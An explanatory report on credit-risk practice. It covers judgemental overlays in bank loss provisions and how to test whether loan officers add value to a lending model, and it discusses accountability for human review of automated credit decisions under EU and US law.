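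Banks also used crude methods to estimate the gap. Some included new risks only through their effect on forecasts of national income. The ECB objects that a trade war might leave national income unchanged while bankrupting firms that depend on exports. About a third of the banks lacked a sound process for using information and relied too heavily on purely subjective judgement.

The ECB found that 44% of the banks had no clear allocation of tasks and involved finance and business staff little or not at all. The risk department did most of the work at these banks, with few checks. This can leave out the people who know the borrowers, which defeats much of the purpose of asking for expert judgement.

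Many banks applied overlays to the total provision instead of raising the probabilities of default (PDs) of the borrowers affected. An overlay of £5 million may be the right total, but it doesn't show which loans should move to Stage 2. Take a £100,000 loan that the borrower must repay in one sum after four years. If the PD is 4% a year and the bank would lose half the loan in a default, the expected loss is £2,000 over the next 12 months but about £7,500 over four years. A bank that wrongly leaves the loan in Stage 1 provides only for the 12-month loss, so it sets aside about £5,500 too little even if its PD is right. Only 49% of the banks let their overlays affect the choice of stage, fully or partly. The others set aside less on average, although the ECB's comparison doesn't allow for differences between the banks' borrowers.

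UK banks had trouble deciding when to end an overlay. Saporta found that they had made limited progress on rules to stop staff from removing pandemic overlays before the underlying problem was solved. They had also done little to find out whether a low estimate came from temporarily distorted data or from a lasting weakness in the model, which a bank needs to know to set an end date without guessing.

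### How large overlays became

In the UK, the average adjustment changed direction within a year:

| Date | Average effect on the models' estimate of losses | Range across banks | Largest adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | −9% | Below −30% to +73% | Reduced predicted losses because government support would prevent defaults |
| June 2021 | +21% | +7% to +78% | Raised predicted losses because past support had made borrowers look safer than they were |

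These figures, from Saporta's letter, include changes that banks made inside their models as well as overlays added afterwards. Experts were correcting the two errors in the invented unemployment example, first the model's exaggerated response to a bad economy and then its reliance on clean payment records. In June 2020, some banks cut their models' estimates sharply while others raised them by more than half. Differences in borrowers and models explain some of this range, but probably not all of it.

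In the euro area, overlays made up about a quarter of provisions on loans in Stages 1 and 2. The ECB saw no downward trend between the end of 2020 and the end of 2023, as banks replaced pandemic overlays with overlays for energy, inflation, interest rates and the climate. Supervisors probably contributed to this. Between the two reviews, the share of banks that provisioned for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55%, after the ECB told banks individually what to improve.

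The European Banking Authority, which writes common rules for EU banks, found that banks often consider overlays temporary, according to Management Solutions' *IFRS 9 Implementation by EU institutions*. Individual adjustments may well be temporary, but overlays as a whole have lasted for years, though they have recently started to shrink. *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), by the audit firm Forvis Mazars, found that overlays at major European banks continued to decline on average in 2025. In the UK, Bailey reports that adjustments for borrowers struggling with higher prices and interest rates have generally fallen too.

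Large overlays also make banks harder for outsiders to compare. Damyanova and Lozano (2025) report that overlays distorted measures of banks' health during the pandemic and were doing so again after the US announced new tariffs in April 2025. If one bank sets aside 2.5% and another 2.0%, an investor can't easily tell whether the first has riskier borrowers or a more pessimistic committee.

### Predicting losses or smoothing profits

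A bank can use overlays to make its profits look steadier. Suppose it earns £60 million in one year and £40 million in the next. If it adds an overlay of £10 million in the first year and removes it in the second, it can report £50 million both times. Because the overlay is based on judgement, an outsider would struggle to prove that the risk never existed.

The ECB found that, at the end of 2023, banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, while their model-based provisions showed no such link. It concluded that overlays can be used to manage earnings as well as to forecast losses honestly. The comparison covers 51 banks on a single date, so it can't show that any of them moved profit from one year to another. Profitable banks may also do more of the kind of lending that is exposed to new risks the models miss. Still, the link with profits would probably be weaker if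 overlays reflected only risk.

Other studies measure total provisions, so they can't separate overlays from models. Slides from the ECB (2023) show that under IFRS 9, banks with more spare capital set aside more both before and after a borrower defaulted. Under older national rules, which some euro-area banks still used, the effect was weaker and appeared only after default. The slides describe the pattern as "provisioning as much as you can afford". In *Manager characteristics and the informativeness of banks' loan loss provisioning*, individual managers accounted for about 19% of banks' provisions, and where they used more discretion, the provisions matched later losses less well. But Behn and Couaillier found in *Same same but different* that provisions before default were higher under IFRS 9 than under the national rules, so the standard does seem to make banks prepare earlier.

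None of these studies compares overlays alone with later losses. Banks could do this with their own records by checking the model's figure and the adjusted figure against the outcome for each portfolio. Overlays should be largest where the model later proves least accurate if they reflect experts' insight, but should follow the bank's earnings if experts are using them to smooth profits. In 2021, Saporta recommended testing estimates before and after adjustment. Four years later, Bailey still listed monitoring estimates both ways among the areas where banks needed to make progress.

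### When to rebuild the model

The main argument for overlays is that the alternatives are often worse. A bank that waits for data on a new risk will have no provision for it when the first losses occur, and one that forces the risk into a model with too little data may make the model less accurate for other risks. The ECB therefore calls overlays the best solution where data are lacking, if banks use sound methods, and expects the lack of data to persist. Saporta's letter places more emphasis on the danger of leaving a weak model in place and calls adjustments "only a temporary solution".

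Each position makes sense for some overlays. A bank that adds an overlay for a new trade conflict may have no data to fit a model to, but if it adds one for interest rates every year, it will accumulate data on how borrowers cope with higher rates, and at some point it should include rates in the model. Bailey reports that more UK banks now use interest rates as a key input in new models for household lending, but that they have made less progress with models for companies. A bank could require a decision on whether to rebuild the model whenever it renews an overlay for the same reason a second time.

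Banks have reasons to delay fixing their models. The experts who calculate overlays are often the ones who would rebuild or check the models, and Saporta found that some banks postponed independent model reviews during the pandemic to work on adjustments. The ECB adds that better information about risk tends to increase provisions, which gives banks little incentive to look for it. An overlay can also make the problem less visible. If the model's estimate falls from 2.0% to 1.5% while losses stay at 2.2%, and the committee fills the gap each year, the total looks accurate and people outside the committee may not notice that the model is getting worse.

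An overlay on provisions also doesn't change which loans the bank makes. The bank in the example could set aside £5 million for losses caused by its existing borrowers' energy bills and still approve the next bakery's loan using the old probability of default.

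## Measuring whether the person improves the result

A lender that pays officers to review its model's decisions needs to know whether the reviews improve those decisions. That means comparing the reviewed decisions with the ones the model would have made alone. Comparing officers who use the model with officers who don't only tests whether the model helps the officers. Even if it does, the model might make better decisions without them.

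### Three results to compare

The lender needs three results for similar applications: what the model earns alone, what officers earn alone and what they earn together. Complementarity means that the two together do better than the better of the two alone. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications for loans that earn £600 if the borrower repays and lose £5,000 if she defaults:

| Who decides | Loans approved | Defaults | Profit |
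|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 720 | 54 | £129,600 |
| Model alone | 700 | 40 | £196,000 |
| Officers with the model | 710 | 44 | £179,600 |

The lender would earn £16,400 more by letting the model decide alone than by having officers use it, even before saving the officers' wages. The company that sold the model could still truthfully say that the model raised the officers' profit by £50,000.

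Officers and the model must be compared on similar applications, because a lender that refers its hardest files to officers will see more defaults on their loans, however well they judge. In an experiment with old files, officers and the model can assess the same cases, but in live lending the lender can act on only one decision per application.

### What declined loans hide

If officers have the final say, each application falls into one of four groups:

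| | Officer approves | Officer declines |
|---|---|---|
| Model would approve | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | No repayment record |
| Model would decline | Lender sees whether the borrower repays | No repayment record |

When the officer and the model agree on whether to lend and on what terms, the officer changes nothing. Her contribution is therefore the profit on loans that only she approved, minus the profit the lender would have made on loans that only the model would have approved. The lender has no data on the second amount because it never made those loans.

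Suppose officers approve 100 applicants whom the model declined at a predicted PD of 15%, and 12 default. The 88 good loans earn £52,800 and the 12 bad ones lose £60,000, so the lender loses £7,200. These applicants defaulted less often than the model predicted, and 15 defaults would have cost the lender £24,000. But if the officers had followed the model and declined all 100, the lender would have lost nothing. The lender would have made a profit only with ten or fewer defaults.

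Even the officers' better choice may not reflect skill. If the PDs were 15% and the officers picked applicants at random, there would be about a one in four chance of 12 defaults or fewer. The model's PDs may also be too high for such applicants, in which case a random choice would do just as well.

Now suppose the same officers declined another 100 applicants whom the model would have approved at a PD of 6%. Their overall contribution depends on what those applicants would have done:

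| Defaults among the 100, if the lender had approved them | Profit on those loans | Officers' overall contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 6, as the model predicted | £26,400 | −£33,600 |
| 15 | −£24,000 | +£16,800 |

The lender can't fill this gap with the model's own PDs, because that would mean assuming the model was right about the applicants it and the officers disagreed on.

### Getting the missing results

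The easiest step is to record the model's decision beside the officer's, for declined applications as well as approved ones. The record should include the model's proposed amount, interest rate and term, because officers can change those too. The lender can then count how often officers' decisions are stricter than the model's and how often they are more lenient. If officers enter their own decision before they see the model's, the lender also learns what they would have done alone. But the lender can't tell from these records whether a declined applicant would have repaid.

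To learn whether declined applicants would have repaid, the lender can approve a small random sample of them. If it approves one in twenty, each of these loans represents twenty applicants in the estimate. The lender loses an average of £16 per loan at a probability of default of 11%, compared with £240 at 15%, so it makes sense to sample more heavily near the cut-off and adjust the weights to match.

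A sample of 200 loans at a PD of 15% would cost about £48,000 and measure the default rate to within about five percentage points. That is enough to reveal a badly wrong model, but telling 15% from 12% would take about 2,000 loans in each group, and the group at a PD of 15% would cost the lender about £480,000. Some borrowers would also end up with debts they couldn't repay. Smaller loans would reduce both the lender's losses and the borrowers' debts, though a borrower who repays a small loan might have defaulted on a larger one.

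A lender can also avoid the problem by randomly assigning each application to the model alone, to officers alone or to officers with the model. It then compares profit per application across the three groups, counting a declined application as zero. It doesn't need to know whether any particular declined applicant would have repaid, because the other groups contain similar applicants, some of whom got loans.

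The trial has to be large, because a few defaults can hide a small gain. Suppose the lender approves half its applications, 5% of its borrowers default, and it earns £160 per application on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of £25 per application, it would need about 19,000 applications in each group.

Neither the randomised lending trial by Jansen and colleagues nor the one by Costello and colleagues compared all three arrangements. *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, a registered trial, planned to randomise loan officers' access to an AI assistant trained on their bank's past loans. Testing for complementarity would also require the assistant's own decisions on the same applications.

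A lender's normal procedures sometimes include random assignment, so no special trial is needed. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) uses Lending Club's random selection of some borrowers for verification, which gave a person the chance to review their loans.

Without random assignment, researchers have to estimate what the model would have earned. American Banker's *Can loan officers outperform computers* describes an early attempt with about 32,000 borrowers at a Chinese lender between 2010 and 2013. To estimate how much the loan officers added, the researcher built an algorithm that made decisions using only recorded data. The World Economic Forum article that found loan officers valuable despite their biases appears to describe the same study.

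### A lender that brought its officers back

The study of Chinese small-business loans by Chen and colleagues is one of the most detailed attempts to measure what loan officers add to a model. The company in the study relied on officers from 2016 to 2020 and on a model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Then regulators capped interest rates, so the company could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the model rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The company hired new officers and let them make the final decisions.

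The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended declining 61% of them, though it proposed terms for those loans too. On average, the officers lent more, for longer and at a lower rate:

| Average terms | Model | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

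In their April 2026 draft, Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers raised profit by an average of 0.21% of the loan amount. The effect varied widely (standard deviation 6.2%), and the officers lowered profit on 43% of loans. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the model's recommendations. The calculation doesn't subtract the officers' pay.

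An example from the study's appendix shows how the researchers estimated the model's profit. The model recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, on which the company earned 5,933 yuan. Because the model's limit was half the officer's, the researchers assumed the borrower would have drawn half as much under it. They estimated a profit of 3,491 yuan on that 50,000 yuan, so the officer appears to have added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the sum borrowed.

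But the model's limit would have let this borrower draw the full 100,000 yuan. If he had, profit under the model's limit would have been about 6,980 yuan, and the officer would have lowered profit by about 1% of the loan. The method therefore tends to favour officers who approve higher limits, as long as the borrower repays. In both drafts, the difference between the officer's limit and the model's explained more than a third of the variation in the officers' measured contribution.

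### How one assumption reversed the average

In the December 2025 draft, the officers had lowered profit on average:

| | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans studied | 18,490 | 18,490 |
| Average profit with officers | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Estimated average profit under the model | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution, as a share of the loan | −0.50% | +0.21% |
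| Standard deviation | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Loans on which officers raised profit | 52% | 57% |

The difference comes from a change in the interest rate that Chen and colleagues assigned to loans the model had declined. The sample doesn't explain it, because the April draft starts with 61 more loans but also excludes 61 more that hadn't matured, and the actual profits are identical.

In December, they used the rate the model had proposed. These rates were often so high that borrowers might have refused them, which would make the model's estimated profit too large. In April, they used the average rate on loans approved in the previous month, reasoning that the company would have lent the money to someone else. This lowered the model's estimated profit by 1,268 yuan per loan.

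The December draft had already tried the second approach as a side test and reported that the conclusions were the same. The same circumstances did go with better or worse decisions, but the average switched from a loss to a gain. If the loans were independent, chance would make the average uncertain by only about 0.09 percentage points either way. The new assumption moved it by 0.70 points, so the choice of assumption matters far more here than the sample size.

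The April version is also inconsistent. It takes the interest rate from other borrowers but the repayments from the borrower whom the model declined, so if he defaults, the calculation assigns a loss to the model too. For the 100 loans in the earlier example, with the same amounts and rates for the officers and the model, this method would put the officers' contribution at zero instead of −£7,200.

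It can also understate what officers add. An officer who approves a sound firm that the model would have rejected gets credit only for any difference in loan terms, not for the approval. The company had brought officers back because the model refused too many applicants, so it may have had no other borrowers waiting. In that case, the money would otherwise have gone unlent, and the officers could have added much more than 0.21%, provided the loans the model declined were profitable as a group.

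### Would the borrower have defaulted on the model's terms?

About 16% of the loans in the study defaulted. Chen and colleagues assumed that these borrowers would also have defaulted on the model's terms. Miao Liu, who had studied similar loan officers, called this the "most troubling" assumption in his discussion of the paper. A larger or longer loan can cause a default, and an officer's judgement does the most damage in those cases.

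Suppose an officer lends a shop £20,000 when the model recommended £10,000. The shop can't keep up with the payments and defaults, and the lender loses half the loan, £10,000. The shop would have repaid the smaller loan, earning the lender £1,000, so the officer's decision cost £11,000. The study assumes that the shop would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, losing the lender £5,000, so the officer's decision appears to have cost only £5,000.

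The assumption can also bias the comparison against the officers. They charged less and gave borrowers more time, which makes a loan easier to repay. With equal monthly instalments, a borrower would pay about 7,600 yuan a month on the officers' average terms and about 8,700 yuan on the model's, even though the officers lent more. Some borrowers who coped with the officers' terms might therefore have defaulted on the model's. It isn't clear which error is larger.

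In their May 2026 slides, Chen and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the company's collection department sets the repayment schedule independently. They also repeated the analysis using only loans that didn't default and found broadly similar patterns, though some links with soft information became weaker. Because this test leaves out the defaults, it can't show whether officers caused any of them.

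Liu suggests estimating how the chance of late payment depends on the amount, rate and term, and then predicting that chance under the model's terms. This would be an improvement, but officers presumably give larger loans to borrowers they trust, so a simple estimate could make large loans look safer than they are. The company could get a more reliable answer by varying the size of some loans at random.

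Liu's other main objection is that the study includes only approved loans, so it leaves out applicants whom the officers declined. If officers declined many firms that the model would have accepted, the study misses both their good refusals and their bad ones. Liu proposes that the company count these cases. He would worry little if they made up less than 5% of applications but would want stronger caveats at 20% or 30%.

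### Soft information, personal ties and targets

Chen and colleagues also looked at which circumstances went with better or worse decisions. The April draft gives these differences in the officers' contribution, compared with other loans and measured in percentage points of the loan amount:

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
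| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flows | 15% | +0.44 |
| Notes are long | 25% | +0.37 |
| A client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the firm's prospects | 14% | +0.22 |
| Officer approves the loan during the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |
| Officer approves the loan around a national holiday | 5% | −0.39 |
| Officer asks for data the model has already used | 18% | −0.48 |
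| The employee who handled the application works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in approvals that day | 41% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |

The company had put up a large screen that showed each officer's approvals in real time, so everyone knew who was behind.

The evidence that personal ties and targets do harm is stronger than the evidence that soft information helps. When Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have drawn the same amount under the model, up to the limit it set, three of the five links with soft information became too weak to distinguish from zero. The losses linked to shared origins, remote areas and slow approvals shrank but remained clear. The amount that borrowers would have drawn also affects the appendix example.

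The reasons for the differences are less certain than the table may suggest. In their December draft, Chen and colleagues treated a borrower's other loans as a sign of complexity. In the April draft, they treated them as a sign of algorithm aversion, because they expect the model to handle such cases better. They also replaced several measures between the drafts, including an officer's lack of experience in the borrower's industry. All twelve circumstances, together with the month, the industry and the individual officer, explained only about 3% of the variation. A lender could use the results to find problems worth investigating, but not to predict whether an officer will improve a particular loan.

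On 1 July 2024, the company began judging officers equally on the number of loans they approved and on the default rate of their loans over the previous year. Several of the differences then changed:

| Circumstance | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| The employee who handled the application works in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
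| Officer is behind in approvals | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Busiest hours | 0.00 | −0.60 |

We might expect this pattern if the officers started taking more care. An officer now had more to lose by doing favours for people from home, but careful work was harder to keep up in a busy hour. The scheme didn't remove the pressure from the screen, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half of the evaluation.

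However, the company changed the rules for everyone at once, so the comparison has no control group. The officers also had six more months of experience by the second half of the year. And because the study leaves out loans that hadn't matured, it probably excludes more of the later loans, especially those with long terms. The company could have separated the scheme's effect from these others by introducing it for half the officers first.

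### Results from other fields

Research outside lending gives little reason to assume that a person and a model will do better together than either would alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were older, so the results are limited evidence about current ones.

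*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated follow-up to that study, includes newer research and finds the same pattern. It measures differences in standard deviations, so that it can combine results from different tasks:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

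If results follow a bell curve, a gap of −0.35 means the average combined result beats only about 36% of the results from the better of the two alone. This test is slightly harsh because the better one is picked after the results are known, so some of its advantage is luck. It is still the relevant comparison for a bank that could use only the model or only its officers.

Many experiments don't measure how well the AI performs alone, which is the comparison such a bank needs. *AutoAnalysis* draws on 1,955 results for people with and without AI, but only 171 of these (about 9%) also include a measurement of the AI alone. The results also varied greatly between experiments, and the 2024 analysis found that the type of task and the relative ability of people and AI affected them. The average is therefore a weak guide to what one lender would find with its own officers, model and borrowers.

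## Making the human step accountable

A bank might want an officer to sign every refusal even if it finds that its officers add nothing to profit, because it wants a person who can explain the decision, correct it and answer for it. Critics reply that the signature often makes a flawed system look acceptable and gives the bank someone to blame when the system fails.

### Two arguments about a refused loan

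Suppose the bakery's bank refuses its loan at a PD of 8.2%, and the baker phones to ask why. An officer can tell her that the three months over the overdraft limit counted most. If she explains that a hospital paid her late, the officer can ask for the hospital's letter and approve the loan. The model can't consider the letter because it has no input for it. If the officer gets it wrong, the bank knows whom to question, which gives the officer a reason to take care.

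Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, criticised this reasoning in 2022 after examining 41 policies that called for people to oversee such algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person with the final say.

The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for what happens when a system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technological system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which protects the driver in a crash.

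Both criticisms apply to a second officer, who has to confirm 200 refusals in an eight-hour day, one every 2.4 minutes. She needs her manager's consent to approve a firm that the model refused, and her manager counts the files she closes. The hospital's letter is on page 30 of the bakery's file, and she confirms the refusal without seeing it. When the baker complains, the bank replies that an experienced officer reviewed the case. It then reprimands the officer for missing the letter, but doesn't change the model, her workload or the manager's target.

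Defenders of human review have the first kind of officer in mind and critics have the second, so much of their dispute is about which kind a bank employs. Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to show evidence that people can do the planned oversight. That seems a fair demand of banks too, since officers improved decisions in some of the lending studies and made them worse in others.

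A bank can also ask who was in a position to prevent a particular error:

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The screen showed another firm's accounts, and the officer had time to check | The officer |
| The letter was in the file, but she had 2.4 minutes | Whoever set the workload |
| She read the letter but couldn't approve the loan | Whoever set the limits on overrides |
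| The model overstates the risk of every firm with late-paying customers | The model's owner and its validator |
| The cut-off is stricter than the bank's costs justify | The committee that chose it |

A signature on the refusal identifies only the officer, who is responsible for just the first of these errors.

A lender could instead automate routine refusals and let applicants ask for a review. If 20 of the 200 refused applicants asked, the officer would have 24 minutes for each review. But a baker who doesn't know that her overdraft record caused the refusal may never ask for one.

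### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken or misleading. All twelve could fail at the bakery's bank:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The system will work in the conditions it was designed for | Interest rates triple after the bank fits the model |
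| It will hand unusual cases to a person | It gives the bakery an ordinary PD and refuses without a referral |
| Automation doesn't influence human judgement | The officer sees 8.2% and looks for reasons to refuse |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | She confirms refusals unread |
| The reviewer has the authority to decide | She needs her manager's consent |
| People and machines work better together | She reverses more right decisions than wrong ones |
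| She has the means to override the system | The software has no button for it |
| Explanations improve oversight | A tidy chart makes the misleading overdraft record more convincing |
| Oversight can make up for a poor system | The bank tests the model less because officers will "catch" its errors |
| The reviewer knows what to do | Nobody has told her what justifies an override |
| She is able to do it | She is tired after 150 files |
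| She has suitable intentions | Her bonus depends on the number of files she closes |

Most of the EDPS's examples come from outside finance. In Poland, a system sorted jobseekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019, and employment advisers could change the result. But they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. Australia's Robodebt system sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but many passed them without reviewing them properly, under targets that rewarded volume.

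The EDPS chose these cases to illustrate failures, so they show how oversight fails but not how often. Its practical advice doesn't depend on the frequency. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone. After a failure, the organisation should look for causes in the workload, procedures and design before blaming the reviewer.

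### Lending staff who can't see the whole process

A bank can't explain a refusal if each employee understands only one part of it. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Germany interviewed people involved in lending. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025) describes how a credit agency supplies a score, which the bank's software turns into a green, yellow or red light, much like the three queues in US car lending. Risk analysts decide the yellow cases. Front-desk staff advise customers and can see their scores, but have no say when the light is green or red.

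HIIG found that no person or institution had a complete overview of this process. Some employees didn't know whether their system followed fixed rules or used AI. If the baker asked at the front desk why she got a red light, the employee might see her score but not know how the agency had calculated it. In the process HIIG describes, an applicant who gets a red light can be refused before any analyst sees the file, although one credit-risk expert told HIIG that people make the decision in the end.

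Staff sometimes worked around the rules. An adviser recalled thinking the bank could never offer a mortgage to parents who were on parental leave, until a caseworker told him to process their application manually. HIIG considers this kind of human judgement indispensable. The interviews give plausible examples of its value, but HIIG's account doesn't compare the loans analysts approved with those the software would have chosen.

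### Customers follow advice more when a banker is involved

Seeing that an employee is involved can also affect what customers do, whether or not she improves the decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) studied this in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, working with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans.

In one experiment, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans before and after seeing a model's risk rating. The bankers had the final say, and their final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time. They were right about three percentage points less often than the model, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But with so few bankers, the true gap could plausibly be as large as eight points, so the experiment is only weak evidence that they did not reduce accuracy.

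The researchers then analysed the choices of 130 customers at two branches. For each of ten loans, a customer had €100 and decided whether to invest, once before receiving advice and once after. The researchers told 45 customers that the advice came from an AI and 42 that it came from a banker working with AI. The other 43 got the same advice as the second group but heard only about the banker.

| Comparison | Difference in how often customers followed the advice |
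|---|---|
| Banker with AI, compared with AI alone | +15.5 points |
| The same, for riskier loans | +21.3 points |
| The same, for less risky loans | +9.4 points, but possibly due to chance |
| Banker with AI, compared with "banker" | −5.4 points, but possibly due to chance |

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time if they thought a banker was involved and 68% if they didn't. Seven of the ten recommendations were right in each version, so following them was usually the better choice. Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by about 45%. The estimate uses logarithms, which give heavy weight to large losses, so the average customer did not necessarily end up with 45% more money.

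To find out why customers reacted this way, the researchers ran an online experiment that produced usable data from 87 participants. Everyone got identical advice and was told it was right about 70% of the time. Mentioning a banker still made people follow it 7.1 points more often. Participants didn't seem to think bankers were better at the task, since they expected a banker alone to be right less than 70% of the time. The researchers conclude that the main cause was emotional trust, a feeling of comfort in relying on a person, especially among people who were unsure of their own choices.

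The evidence that emotional trust causes the effect is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Allowing for differences in emotional trust reduced the effect only from 7.1 to 5.9 points. And because the researchers measured trust after people had made their choices, following the advice may have led some to report more trust.

Customers in the savings bank could not see how carefully a banker had checked the advice. They were told that it came from one banker, but the researchers had used the most common answer among the bankers who assessed each loan. The researchers had good reasons for this, including the bank's wish to give everyone in a group the same advice. Still, probably no single banker had made the exact set of recommendations that customers were relying on.

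A bank could produce the same extra trust by adding a banker's name to advice she hardly read. If the advice is bad, more customers will follow it and lose money, as Yang and colleagues warn. They didn't study refusals, but a baker who believes an officer examined her file closely may see little point in challenging a refusal. The bank should therefore claim only the checks it can prove. For example, it should write "an officer read your accounts" only if she opened them.

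### Who answers under the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, so it would cover the baker as a sole trader but not a bakery that is a company. Article 22 gives her the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects her significantly, as the refusal of a loan can. A lender may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if she explicitly consents. When the lender relies on the contract or her consent, it must let her have a person intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

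The word "solely" gives lenders a reason to add a person who does very little. In 2018 guidance, EU data-protection authorities said that a token gesture isn't enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that both EU laws still fall short on the quality of oversight.

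In a 2023 case before the EU Court of Justice, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

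An officer's signature therefore doesn't determine who has to answer to the applicant. If officers refuse almost everyone with a low score, the agency has probably made an automated decision. If they often lend to such applicants after looking at other evidence, the agency has a better argument that it didn't. To show which is true, the lender needs records of how often officers depart from the score.

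In 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that such customers are entitled to a clear explanation of how the process used their data to reach the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result may be. The bakery's bank could say that the bakery would have passed with two months over its limit instead of three. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

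Such an explanation covers only the automated part of the decision. If an officer refused the loan because she suspected the hospital's letter was forged, a sentence about overdrafts would describe the model correctly but mislead the baker about why she refused it.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 14, developers must enable people to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop the system. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties fall on the developer and the lender, so the Act gives neither of them grounds to hold the reviewer responsible for a faulty system. Lawmakers have postponed the duties for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

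The AI Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. HIIG reports that lenders still mostly use such rules, so some traffic-light systems may fall outside the Act, even if one of their input scores comes from a learned model. The GDPR applies in either case. A bank may struggle to work out its duties if its employees don't know which kind of system it has.

US law focuses on the reasons for a refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rules that implement it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. The reasons must be the ones the lender actually used, and it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. The law also covers business loans, with looser requirements for larger firms.

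The official commentary on these rules also covers referrals, where a score leaves an application in a grey area and a person decides it. If that person refuses it, the lender must draw its reasons from both the score and the person's assessment. A lender that doesn't record why its officer refused can't be sure that the reasons in its letter are accurate.

### What to record

The officer should record her part of the decision when she makes it, because an explanation that she writes after a complaint may be a guess. Suppose she had asked for the hospital's letter and refused the bakery because it hadn't arrived:

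| Item | Entry for the bakery | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and output | Version 4.2, the inputs used, a PD of 8.2% and a cut-off of 6% | Whether the calculation gives the same result |
| What the officer saw | The PD, its three inputs and the firm's accounts, but no letter | What she could have known |
| Her reason | The baker blames late payments by a hospital, which hasn't confirmed this | Whether the evidence supports the decision |
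| Her authority | She may approve loans of up to £150,000 with a PD below 10% | Whether she could have decided differently |
| Outcome | Refused on 3 March, letter received on 17 March, approved on 19 March, repaid a year later | Whether the bank corrected the decision, and how it turned out |

If the baker never returned, the last entry should be that nobody knows whether she would have repaid. These records supplement the documents banks keep about the models themselves.

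The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes many of the same items. It covers whether an organisation records and analyses every override, can trace each decision to its grounds, and states in reviewers' task descriptions that they may overrule the system. It also covers whether reviewers can halt the whole system without fear of reprisals. The EDPS wrote it as a self-assessment for EU institutions and warns that it isn't a formal test of compliance. The law firm DLA Piper considers it useful for other organisations too.

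A bank should document an officer's decision as fully when she agrees with the model as when she overrides it. If it asks for reasons only when she overrides, it will know least about the cases where she may have confirmed a refusal without reading anything. Software can log which documents she opened and for how long, but this is weak evidence of attention, since an officer who knows she is being timed can leave a document open without reading it.

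The record should also keep different kinds of evidence apart. Suppose a language model writes that "the bakery is high-risk under our policy because of repeated overdrafts". The reader can't tell whether this came from the credit model, the bank's policy or the language model itself. Tiwari (2026), in *CredWise*, describes a prototype that separates them:

- *Model evidence* is the estimated PD and the inputs that raised or lowered it.
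- *Policy evidence* is the relevant passages from the lender's rules.
- *Analytical evidence* is figures from a loan database, which the system can read but not change.
- *The summary* brings these together for the person who decides.

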